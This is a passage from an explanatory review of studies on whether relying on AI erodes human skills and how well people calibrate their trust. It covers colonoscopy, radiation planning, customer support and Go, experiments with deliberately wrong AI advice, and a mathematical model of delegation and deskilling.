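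| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI but kept no measurable benefit afterwards. Their 36.3% looks like a lasting gain only because the doctors with the lowest rates did few examinations in the last phase, one of them just 14. When the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the gain almost disappeared. The last phase also came nearly two years after these doctors started, so the experience they gained in that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

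The experienced Norwegian doctors are the better comparison with the Polish doctors. Their odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after they stopped using the AI than before they started, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That interval rules out a drop as large as the Polish one for polyps of this size, but the measure leaves out smaller polyps, and the ones the Polish doctors missed may have been small. The experienced Norwegians also got no clear benefit from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

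Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The researchers suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, regular practice without AI might do little for doctors who go back to it the next day, since the Polish doctors were already working without it on some days.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre in Japan for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve in the rooms without AI, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls this reassuring but mentions that the team included developers of the AI.

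*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. But doctors seldom overlook a cancer, so the rooms without AI may also have had sicker patients, even though the researchers tried to match the groups. That would make unaided detection look better than it was.

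Neither the Norwegian nor the Japanese researchers report whether doctors were right to accept or dismiss the AI's marks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on skill after exposure to medical AI.

### Cancer specialists and "intuition rust"

For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with staff at a North American hospital system that had introduced an AI for planning radiation treatment. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to destroy the tumour while sparing healthy organs. Dosimetrists normally draw it up with physicists and doctors, but the AI now produced a first version for them to review and adjust. The researchers ran 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked, with a total of 42 participants.

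Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. After some months, though, a senior doctor told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense immediately when something was off in a complex plan, but now did so less often. A dosimetrist who had normally drawn up three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

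In the only test without the AI, an informal one, a couple of dosimetrists made a plan from scratch during a workshop and took longer than they used to. Ehsan and colleagues give no timings, so the evidence is mostly people's own impressions. People in the learning experiments tended to overrate what they could do alone, which makes experts' reports of getting worse notable. But these experts also had a reason to stress the AI's downsides. Some feared that managers would come to see them as interchangeable, and the team later used records of the AI's mistakes to prevent a staff cut.

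Ehsan and colleagues did not measure calibration either, but they describe how staff decided when to rely on the AI. Even sceptics thought it sensible to accept its plans in routine cases. Experienced staff became wary in unusual cases, and one senior doctor ignored the AI's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. Adjusting reliance to the case in this way is roughly what Lee and See mean by resolution. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted the AI in complex cases too. Nobody could have calculated a reliable overreliance rate, because quite different plans may be acceptable for the same patient.

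Staff asked for help in judging the AI, so the researchers added a display showing who had changed earlier plans, when and why. Staff said it helped them see when not to rely on the AI, and some said watching colleagues handle hard cases sharpened their own skills. Ehsan and colleagues say the display calibrated people's reliance but can't address the root causes of the erosion. One likely reason is that staff accepted most routine plans, for good reason, and whenever they accepted one, they didn't make the plan themselves.

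A few people found their own remedies. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist started a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. Everyone had to commit to an answer and then saw how it compared with the AI's, and the bet took very little time. But these were private habits, and when a physicist called for protected time for manual practice, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

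### Customer support during AI outages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) reports a more encouraging pattern among 5,172 customer-support agents. Their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats, and agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell a little.

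When the assistant broke down without warning, agents who had been using it were still more productive than before they got it. The gains were larger for agents who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely. If agents had only been passing on the AI's replies, their productivity should have fallen back to its old level during the outages.

This is probably because they learned from the suggestions. The company had trained the assistant on past conversations and steered it towards the replies of its best agents, so newcomers saw many examples of how good agents handle problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the weaker agents began to write more like the stronger ones. The best agents had less to learn, since the suggestions were largely based on what people like them already knew.

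New agents get faster with practice even without AI, so the researchers can isolate the AI's effect only by comparing agents who got the assistant at different times. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, also notes that the study covered one kind of work in one firm, and that outages are weaker evidence than a long randomised test. An outage shows what agents can do just after the AI stops, but not what they would remember after months without it.

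Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured reliance by recording how closely agents followed the suggestions, and found that it rose over time. They did not measure calibration, which would have required someone to judge whether each suggestion was better than the agent's own reply. The rise could mean that agents had learned to recognise good suggestions or that they had stopped checking. Newcomers were probably right to follow most suggestions. Quality fell slightly among the best agents, which suggests that some of them accepted replies worse than their own.

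### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Within a few years, anyone with a good home computer could run a program stronger than any human. Professionals now train with these programs but must play tournament games without them, so those games are a continuing record of how well they play unaided.

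Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller difference meant a better move. Players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these novel moves were more likely to be good than before.

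A Go program scored the moves, so a player could score well by memorising the openings a program recommends. But moves that differed from the program's choice also improved, so memorising can't explain all of the improvement. The rise in novelty is harder to interpret, because a move can be new to human Go either because a player invented it or because the player saw a program use it. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that professionals' moves came to match the program's suggestions more often and that they made fewer and smaller mistakes. The improvement was greatest early in the game, where memorising helps most, and among younger players.

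An earlier paper by Shin and two colleagues, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021), suggests that players needed more than the AI's moves to learn from. They could study AlphaGo's published games from 2016, but their play improved mainly after open-source programs appeared in late 2017. With these, a player could try any move, see how the program rated it and follow the continuation it predicted. None of these studies had a control group, because the whole profession got the programs at about the same time. The case for a causal effect therefore depends largely on timing.

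These studies did not test whether players could tell when a program was wrong, and programs can be badly wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available. It won most games by creating a kind of position that KataGo evaluated incorrectly, and human players could learn to do the same. By then, professionals had been training with KataGo for years and their play had improved, so people can apparently learn a lot from an AI without knowing where it fails.

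### What might separate loss from gain

| Setting | What people did while using the AI | How they learned of their mistakes | Later work without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy, Poland | Searched, while the AI marked polyps | Rarely: a missed adenoma usually stays unseen | Worse |
| Radiation planning | Reviewed and adjusted the AI's plan | From colleagues' changes, once the display existed | Worse, by their own account |
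| Customer support | Chose, edited or ignored suggested replies | From the customer's response | Better than before AI |
| Go | Studied with the AI, then competed alone | From the result and the program's rating of each move | Better |

Tsipursky hypothesizes that people keep a skill if they have to act on the AI's advice themselves and then see what happens. A support agent who edits a suggested reply soon finds out whether it satisfied the customer. Many participants in the learning experiments skipped that step by copying a finished answer. No study has varied these conditions separately.

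Acting for oneself does not seem to be enough. The Polish doctors still steered the camera, searched the bowel and made every decision. The AI took over only part of the search, but the detection rate measures that part. Keeping a human in charge is not enough either, because people can remain in charge of a task and stop practising its hardest part.

The feedback explanation fits the table better, but the other colonoscopy studies count against it. Norwegian doctors presumably learned as little about the polyps they missed as Polish doctors did, yet the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss. The editorial on the Japanese study recommends structured feedback for doctors with low detection rates, because three years of AI had not improved their unaided work. This is reasonable, but the study did not test it.

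How much people already know may also affect how much they gain. The support agents who gained most were beginners, while the Polish doctors had little left to learn. But inexperienced doctors in Norway kept no measurable gain, and in Japan the better doctors continued to improve. Go professionals also improved, although they were already among the most skilled people in their field.

The Go players also had an unusually strong reason to learn from the AI's answers, because they knew their income and ranking depended on how well they played without it. The Polish doctors might have AI back the next day, and no one at the time was comparing their performance with and without it. If this incentive matters, employers could create a similar one by regularly testing people without the AI and telling them the results. But tests would take time away from patients or customers, and staff may see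 them as a threat.

A trial could compare some of these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign some colonoscopy doctors to review recordings of the polyps they had missed, then compare the two groups' detection rates on days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI exposure. These would at least separate the effect of the AI from changes in the patients.

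### Calculators and accounting software

Van de Sande and colleagues compare the shift in doctors' skills to the effects of calculators and autopilot. The record on calculators is mostly reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), which covered 79 and 54 classroom studies and found that calculators generally improved pupils' mathematical skills. In Ellington's review, the improvement was clearest when pupils could also use calculators in the test. Without them, the results were mixed but showed no overall harm. The exception in Hembree and Dessart's review was American fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills.

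These pupils still had maths lessons, so they kept practising, and they also had to decide which calculation to do. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI may have a different effect because it can compose the answer as well as do the calculation, though they call this a hypothesis with limited support. This concern applies more to radiation planning than to polyp detection, because the planning AI produces a complete plan for staff to review.

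Adults at work have no teacher making them practise. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who had used automated software that contained no AI for more than a decade. When they lost the software, the accountants found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They are a real counterpart to the hypothetical bookkeeper who accepts only correct entries.

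## Whether people's reliance stays calibrated

Losing a skill matters less if people can still tell when the AI is wrong. The workplace studies did not measure this ability, but researchers can measure it in experiments, where they control the AI's answers.

### Wrong answers about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. Online text seldom mentions such visual details, so language models tend to make them up, and this one was wrong almost every time.

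The researchers wanted the AI to give bad advice because following good advice is usually sensible. If people say "I don't know" less often when they have a reliable AI, it may be because they know more.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and those who could ask it declined 3%.

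The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared whether people asked for it or not.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, without AI | Right answers, with AI |
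|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups not paid for accuracy, people were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. Only experiment 2 measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it in the unpaid groups. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents these figures alongside a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, as if they all came from one comparison. In experiment 2, those answers fell only from 17% to 1%, perhaps because asking people how confident they were had encouraged them to guess.

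The fall in accuracy is more troubling than the fall in "I don't know" answers. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have gotten questions wrong that they would have gotten right without it.

Payment closed only about a third of the accuracy gap between people with and without AI in experiments 3 and 4. When people could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked less often (in experiment 3, 4.5 times out of six, against 5.3 for the others). But on that experiment's averages, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions under the payment rule, and someone without AI about 3 cents. Answering "I don't know" to all six would have cost nothing. The sums were small, though not trivial next to a basic fee of 30 pence, and nobody knows whether larger ones would help more.

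### What a test with only wrong advice can show

The experiments show that people often fail to recognise a fluent wrong answer, even when they can decline to answer. The experiments can't show how well calibrated people are overall, because that also depends on whether people accept right answers, and the AI gave almost none.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants were not delegating sensibly because the advice was so bad. But the participants didn't know it was bad, since nobody told them which answers were wrong, and many had probably used AI systems that were right far more often. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading commercial models in July 2026, all three failed on one question but were often right on the others. A confidence of 76 out of 100 would be about right for an AI that is correct three times out of four.

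The result therefore applies mainly to cases where a usually dependable AI gets a question it can't answer and the user has no way of knowing. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If they do, most of the change would be an improvement.

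### Advice that is right half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 participants seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could ask a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting one, at random.

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart only slightly. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong.

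On average, then, people did about five points better with an AI that was wrong half the time than with no AI. If they behaved the same way at other levels of accuracy, any AI that was right more than about 36% of the time would raise their scores on these puzzles. Current models do better than that on most everyday questions, so even people whose reliance is badly calibrated will often get better results with an AI than without one. Nave sets a higher standard, telling Wharton Executive Education (2026) that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong".

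Shaw and Nave came closer to that standard in their third experiment, with 450 people. Some got 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. It also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92% compared with 88%. Both kinds of error were lower, so the group was better calibrated, not just more suspicious. But it still followed most of the wrong answers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

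People can also give advice too little weight. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes two experiments by Joshua Zonca and colleagues, in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers of differing quality. Participants consistently overrated their own judgement, even after the researchers told them how good they and the adviser were, which hurt them most when the adviser was best. People seem to accept that an adviser is better in general but not in the case in front of them. Whether people rely too much or too little on advice may depend on how they receive it, since a chatbot gives reasons as well as an answer.

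### Learning from feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback without adding payment. Students answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic, probability and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

In the third of their four experiments, 203 students had these conversations. The AI was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the AI always argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt about 95% sure of. The table shows how many students gave up that answer.

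| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers adjusted their reliance to the AI's record. The others relied on a bad AI about as much as on a good one, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. They could partly judge the AI's quality, since during the first four conversations they accepted its right answers more often than its wrong ones, but with nothing to confirm their doubts, they did not adjust their reliance.

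The 67% is as important as the 21%. These students had seen the AI get everything right, so it was reasonable to trust it, but that trust led two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. Feedback protects people from an AI that is often wrong, but it also gives them reason to stop relying on themselves when the AI is nearly always right.

Jones and colleagues point out that people seldom get feedback this quick or clear. Financial or dietary advice may take years to prove good or bad, and people rarely learn whether an AI's advice caused a job application to fail. The experiment also used an AI instructed to persuade, and its record was either perfect or very poor. It did not test how people respond to an AI that gets one answer in a hundred wrong.

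### Confidence displays

If people can't judge an AI's answer themselves, the AI could display a confidence level with it. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle, participants saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles.

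The AI's confidence label was calibrated on eight puzzles, where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It was miscalibrated on seven, where the AI was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. On the other five, the label showed medium confidence. Seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was calibrated, but by only two when it was miscalibrated. A score for appropriate reliance, which also counted changes in how sure people were of their answers, was 0.47 with calibrated labels and 0.25 with miscalibrated ones. Miscalibrated labels made people accept more wrong answers, but had a larger effect in making them reject right answers labeled low confidence.

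The size of the benefit depends on an unrealistic feature of the experiment. A calibrated label always revealed whether the answer was right, whereas a real AI with well-calibrated confidence would still be wrong on one in ten of the answers it gave with 90% confidence. Fregosi and colleagues also used different puzzles for the two kinds of label and showed them to everyone in the same order, so the puzzles may explain some of the difference.

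Over the whole session, the high and low confidence labels were accurate for only eight of the 15 puzzles, so they were hardly worth following, but people followed them anyway. A good confidence display can make people's reliance more accurate without making them better at judging the answers themselves. They rely on the AI both for the answer and for an assessment of it, and may not notice if the assessment becomes unreliable.

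### Explanations and pauses

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to correct people's reliance on AI only when it was likely to go wrong. Lay people answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed fictional patients. For each of 30 problems, they answered first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer and its confidence. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

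Trust affected even the doctors' decisions. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then had the AI give reasons why its answer might be right when trust had fallen below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust had risen above 8. They measured inappropriate reliance as the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates. When trust was low, the supporting reasons reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38%. The headline result, a reduction of up to 38%, applies only to these moments. When trust was high, the opposing reasons reduced inappropriate reliance by 19% to 36%.

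Making people wait ten seconds before their final answer also helped when trust was high. The delay is easy to add, and it gives people time to think but no new information. A message saying that the AI was thinking, which the researchers hoped would win over people with low trust, made no real difference.

Explanations were less useful when the AI gave them every time, and supporting explanations on every case made the doctors' decisions worse. To give them selectively, an AI needs an estimate of how much the user trusts it. In the experiments, participants reported their own trust. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried five methods of estimating it from behaviour, but none worked well. They acknowledge that users in most real settings don't find out straight away whether a decision was right. Each group also had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people.

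People also need to be able to assess an AI's explanation. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Beginners may need explanations the most and also be the least able to spot bad ones.

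### The speedup illusion

People decide whether to ask an AI for an answer before they decide whether to accept it. The two-by-two table leaves out the first decision, which people can also get wrong.

In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 24 short tasks, from naming an Olympic medallist to summarising a long article, in a study of 1,237 people. Of these, 401 predicted how long the tasks would take, and the other 836 did them, either alone or with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

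One group of people predicted that using the AI would save them 68.5 seconds per task on average. Those who used it took about as long as those who worked alone, and 58 seconds longer than the first group had predicted. Predictions for working alone were accurate on average. People spent most of the time writing their request and reading the response, and the chatbot took only about three seconds to reply, so a faster model would hardly help.

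The AI did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks, and it may save far more on work that takes a person hours. The illusion matters most for small everyday tasks, which people could easily do themselves to stay in practice.

Participants also said that tasks took less effort with the AI, which may explain why they expected to save time. Less effort is a real benefit, so using AI for that reason is not a mistake, though using it only to save time may be. Yu and colleagues suggest that misjudging the time saved could lead people to use AI more, which could make them misjudge it further. They did not test this, and people who used AI more often were no worse at predicting the time.

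### How skill and calibration affect each other

Judging an answer usually takes some of the skill needed to produce it. A person who reviews a diagnosis or a legal argument, for example, needs to know what a good one looks like. But someone who can't write a program can still run it and see that it crashes.

The experiments give some support to this. Shaw and Nave found that people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to be misled by the chatbot's wrong answers. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI persuaded people far more often when they were unsure about a question than when they felt confident. The hospital study of radiation planning found a similar difference between junior and senior staff.

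If relying on the AI also weakens people's ability to spot its errors, the loss of skill and the drop in checking reinforce each other. With less practice, people miss more errors. The errors they miss can't lower their trust, so they think the AI is better than it is and check it even less.

A better AI also weakens people's checking by giving them fewer errors to learn from. Suppose someone reviews 1,000 answers, catches half of the wrong ones, and mistakenly doubts 5% of the right ones. The table shows the results when the AI is right 90% of the time and 99% of the time. In the last column, the person's skill has faded and they catch only one wrong answer in ten.

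| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time | AI right 99% of the time, skill faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answers caught | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50 | 5 | 9 |
| Right answers doubted | 45 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Share of doubts that are justified | 53% | 9% | 2% |

More than half of this person's doubts are justified with the weaker AI, so checking feels worthwhile. With the better AI, more than nine in ten are false alarms, although the person is as skilled as before. If they get accurate feedback, they will learn that their doubts are usually wrong, and it will be reasonable for them to doubt less. The same problem affects an AI that argues against its own answers when trust is high. If it is right 99% of the time, nearly all of those arguments will be against correct answers.

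The last column shows why the loss of skill may go unnoticed. The person now accepts 90% of the AI's wrong answers, up from 50%, but that is only nine wrong answers, down from 50 with the weaker AI. Anyone who looks only at results will see a large improvement. For many purposes they will be right, since a patient would rather have nine errors than 50. The loss of skill would do harm if the remaining errors were unusually serious or if the AI got worse.

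Staying calibrated requires noticing when an AI gets worse, which also depends on skill. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls from 99% to 97%, so that it makes 30 errors in 1,000 answers instead of 10. A person who catches half of the errors would find 15 instead of five, an increase that would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time. A person whose skill has faded, and who catches only a tenth, would find three instead of one. That would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so they would have little reason to suspect that the AI had become less accurate.

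Other people can interrupt the loop. An employer could have a specialist check a sample of the answers to find errors the user missed. The "reliance drills" that Bengio and colleagues list could include deliberate mistakes, which would give people more errors to learn from without making the AI worse in real cases. With either measure, people's own calibration would no longer be their only protection.

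### Effects beyond one session

Researchers have evidence for separate parts of this loop, but the experiments on calibration were too short for anyone's skill to fade much, so they could not show the whole loop. Marcoccia and colleagues asked six questions, Jones and colleagues allowed at most five minutes for each of five conversations, and even Srinivasan and Thomason's participants saw only 30 problems.

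People could calibrate their reliance better in daily life than in short sessions if they gradually learn which tasks their AI handles badly. But the remedies could work less well in daily life, because people might start to ignore a confidence label or a pause once they are used to it. Even people who notice that they rely on an AI too much may not stop, as the chess trial suggested.

To test the loop, researchers would have to measure both unaided performance and calibration in the same people over months, using an AI that makes mistakes about as rarely as real ones do. If the AI is 99% accurate, a person has to see about 5,000 answers to encounter 50 mistakes, which would take roughly a working year at 20 answers a day.

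## A model in which reliance follows performance and skill still falls

A mathematical model can follow the loop between skill and reliance for much longer than an experiment can, although its results depend on its assumptions. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation*, model a person who delegates more when the AI performs better than they do, and less when it performs worse. This is close to what advocates of calibrated reliance recommend, yet people in the model can lose all their skill. (The paper's current title is *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*.)

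### How skill and delegation change

The model has three main quantities, each between 0 and 1. The person's skill at one kind of task is θ (theta), where 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the level of someone who never practises. The delegation level *p* is the share of tasks the person hands to the AI. The AI's skill is θₐ, which is constant in the basic model.

Huang and Vishnoi measure how bad a piece of work is by its squared distance from the best possible, which is (1 − θ)² for the person and (1 − θₐ)² for the AI. If we imagine that each piece of work is either perfect or a complete failure, this number is the failure rate. A skill of 0.4 then means failing 36% of the time, 0.5 means 25%, and 0.8 means 4%.

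Skill changes over time according to the first equation:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

The first term in the square brackets represents learning. People learn faster the more tasks they do themselves (1 − *p*) and the more they still have to learn (1 − θ). The second term represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks they delegate (*p*) and with their current skill (θ). The decay rate Δ (delta) sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor θ(1 − θ) slows change near either end of the skill scale, so complete beginners learn slowly and top experts forget slowly.

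The second equation describes delegation:

d*p*/dt = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The brackets contain the person's cost minus the AI's. This difference is positive when the AI does better work, so delegation rises, and it is negative when the person does better work, so delegation falls. The adaptation rate κ (kappa) sets how quickly people respond to the difference, and *p*(1 − *p*) slows the change when they delegate almost nothing or almost everything.

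In the basic model, people know exactly how good they and the AI are on average, so their trust is calibrated, but they can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

### Two steady states

If someone always delegates the same share *p* of tasks, their skill settles at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*), wherever it started. With a decay rate of Δ = 2, skill settles at 0.82 for someone who delegates 10% of tasks, 0.54 at 30%, and 0.33 at 50%. If they stop delegating, their skill recovers towards 1.

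When people adjust their delegation to performance, the model has two stable steady states, one with full skill and no delegation and one with no skill and full delegation. Every starting combination of skill and delegation leads to one of these states, except those on the boundary between the combinations that lead to each.

The boundary runs through a saddle point, where the person is exactly as good as the AI and learning balances forgetting. A person at this point stays there, but almost any small deviation grows. If they delegate slightly more, they practise less and fall behind the AI, which gives them a reason to delegate even more. The saddle point lies at a delegation level of (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ). With a decay rate Δ of 2 and an AI skill θₐ of 0.5, this is one third.

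In Huang and Vishnoi's standard example, the AI's skill is 0.5, the decay rate is 2 and the adaptation rate is 3. A person starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks. At first, their skill rises by 0.043 per unit of time and their delegation by 0.069. Anyone who tested them at this stage would conclude that the AI was doing no harm. The table shows what happens next, and compares this person with one who keeps delegation at 30% and one who never uses AI.

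| Time | Delegation, adjusting to performance | Skill, adjusting to performance | Skill, always delegating 30% | Skill, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

The skill of the person who adjusts to performance peaks at about 0.43 and then declines towards zero, because they started with a delegation level above the boundary, which is about 0.24 at a skill of 0.4. The person who ignores performance and always delegates 30% ends up slightly better than the AI. Yet each time the first person delegated more, the increase was justified, because the AI was better than they were throughout.

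The AI improves the first person's results for only about a quarter of a unit of time. After that, the person without AI has learned enough to do better overall. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the advantage of using AI always ends for someone who starts out less skilled than the AI, though it lasts longer with a better AI. In their example, its duration jumps from about 1.5 to about 4 units of time when the AI's skill reaches 0.78.

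### A better AI is harder to overtake

A more capable AI enlarges the low-skill region. When the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the delegation level at the saddle point drops from one third to about 0.11. The next table shows roughly how much a person can delegate at the start and still end up fully skilled, with the decay and adaptation rates unchanged.

| Person's starting skill | AI skill 0.5 | AI skill 0.8 |
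|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 16% |

People who are less skilled than the AI keep increasing their delegation until they overtake it. With a better AI, they need to gain more skill to overtake it and get less practice while trying. Beginners can delegate the least before falling into the low-skill region. With an AI skill of 0.5, someone who starts at 0.2 falls into it if they delegate more than about 7% of tasks.

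Experts can end up in the low-skill region too. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for anyone who delegates at all and isn't yet perfect, some level of AI skill short of perfection would put them there. They also simulate an AI that improves over time. As it improves, the region's boundary moves, so a person who would have overtaken today's AI may end up inside the region.

An AI's occasional failures offer people's skills some protection. Huang and Vishnoi show that an AI with uneven performance has the same effect as a steady one with the same average squared error. An AI that does 96% of tasks perfectly and fails completely on the rest therefore counts as having a skill of 0.8, not 0.96.

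### Underrating the AI

Huang and Vishnoi also consider people who misjudge how good the AI is. They compare their own skill with the skill they believe the AI has. The low-skill region grows when people overrate the AI and shrinks when they underrate it.

A small error in estimating the AI's skill can determine whether a person keeps their own. The person in the first table, who correctly put the AI's skill at 0.5, lost all of theirs. If the same person believed the AI's skill was 0.45, they would end up fully skilled. They would still delegate more at first, since even 0.45 is better than their own 0.4. But their delegation would rise more slowly, and their skill would pass 0.45 while they were still doing about two-thirds of the work. From then on, they would delegate less and less.

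People who slightly underestimate the AI therefore keep more of their skill than people who judge it accurately. In this version of the model, the AI's actual skill affects the quality of the work, but what happens to a person's own skill depends only on how good they believe the AI is. An AI that only seems excellent therefore reduces their skill as much as one that is excellent. Huang and Vishnoi also describe a version in which people see the AI's real results whenever they delegate, so a mistaken belief matters less the more they use it. The effects in that version go in the same directions.

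This is a problem for calibration as a design goal. Suppose a designer adds an accurate display of the AI's average performance, and users who had underrated the AI start to trust it as much as its performance warrants. Their results improve immediately, but some of them cross into the low-skill region.

However, the model can't show how much distrust would be best. It assumes that people can become perfect by practising, so someone who never uses the AI always reaches perfect performance eventually, and no amount of distrust is too much if only the final result counts.

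### Judging each answer separately

A defender of calibrated reliance could object that the people in this model are calibrated only on average and can't accept or reject each answer on its merits.

Someone with good enough judgement to spot every error of an AI that is right 95% of the time would still delegate 95% of their decisions. As a rough estimate from the first equation, their skill would settle at about 0.03 with a decay rate of 2.

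The true loss would probably be smaller. Checking an answer is a kind of practice, and Huang and Vishnoi acknowledge that they leave it out and that it could reduce the loss. The cases that an AI gets wrong may also be unusually instructive. But the calculation also assumes that someone with almost no skill can still spot every error, which is unlikely for most kinds of work.

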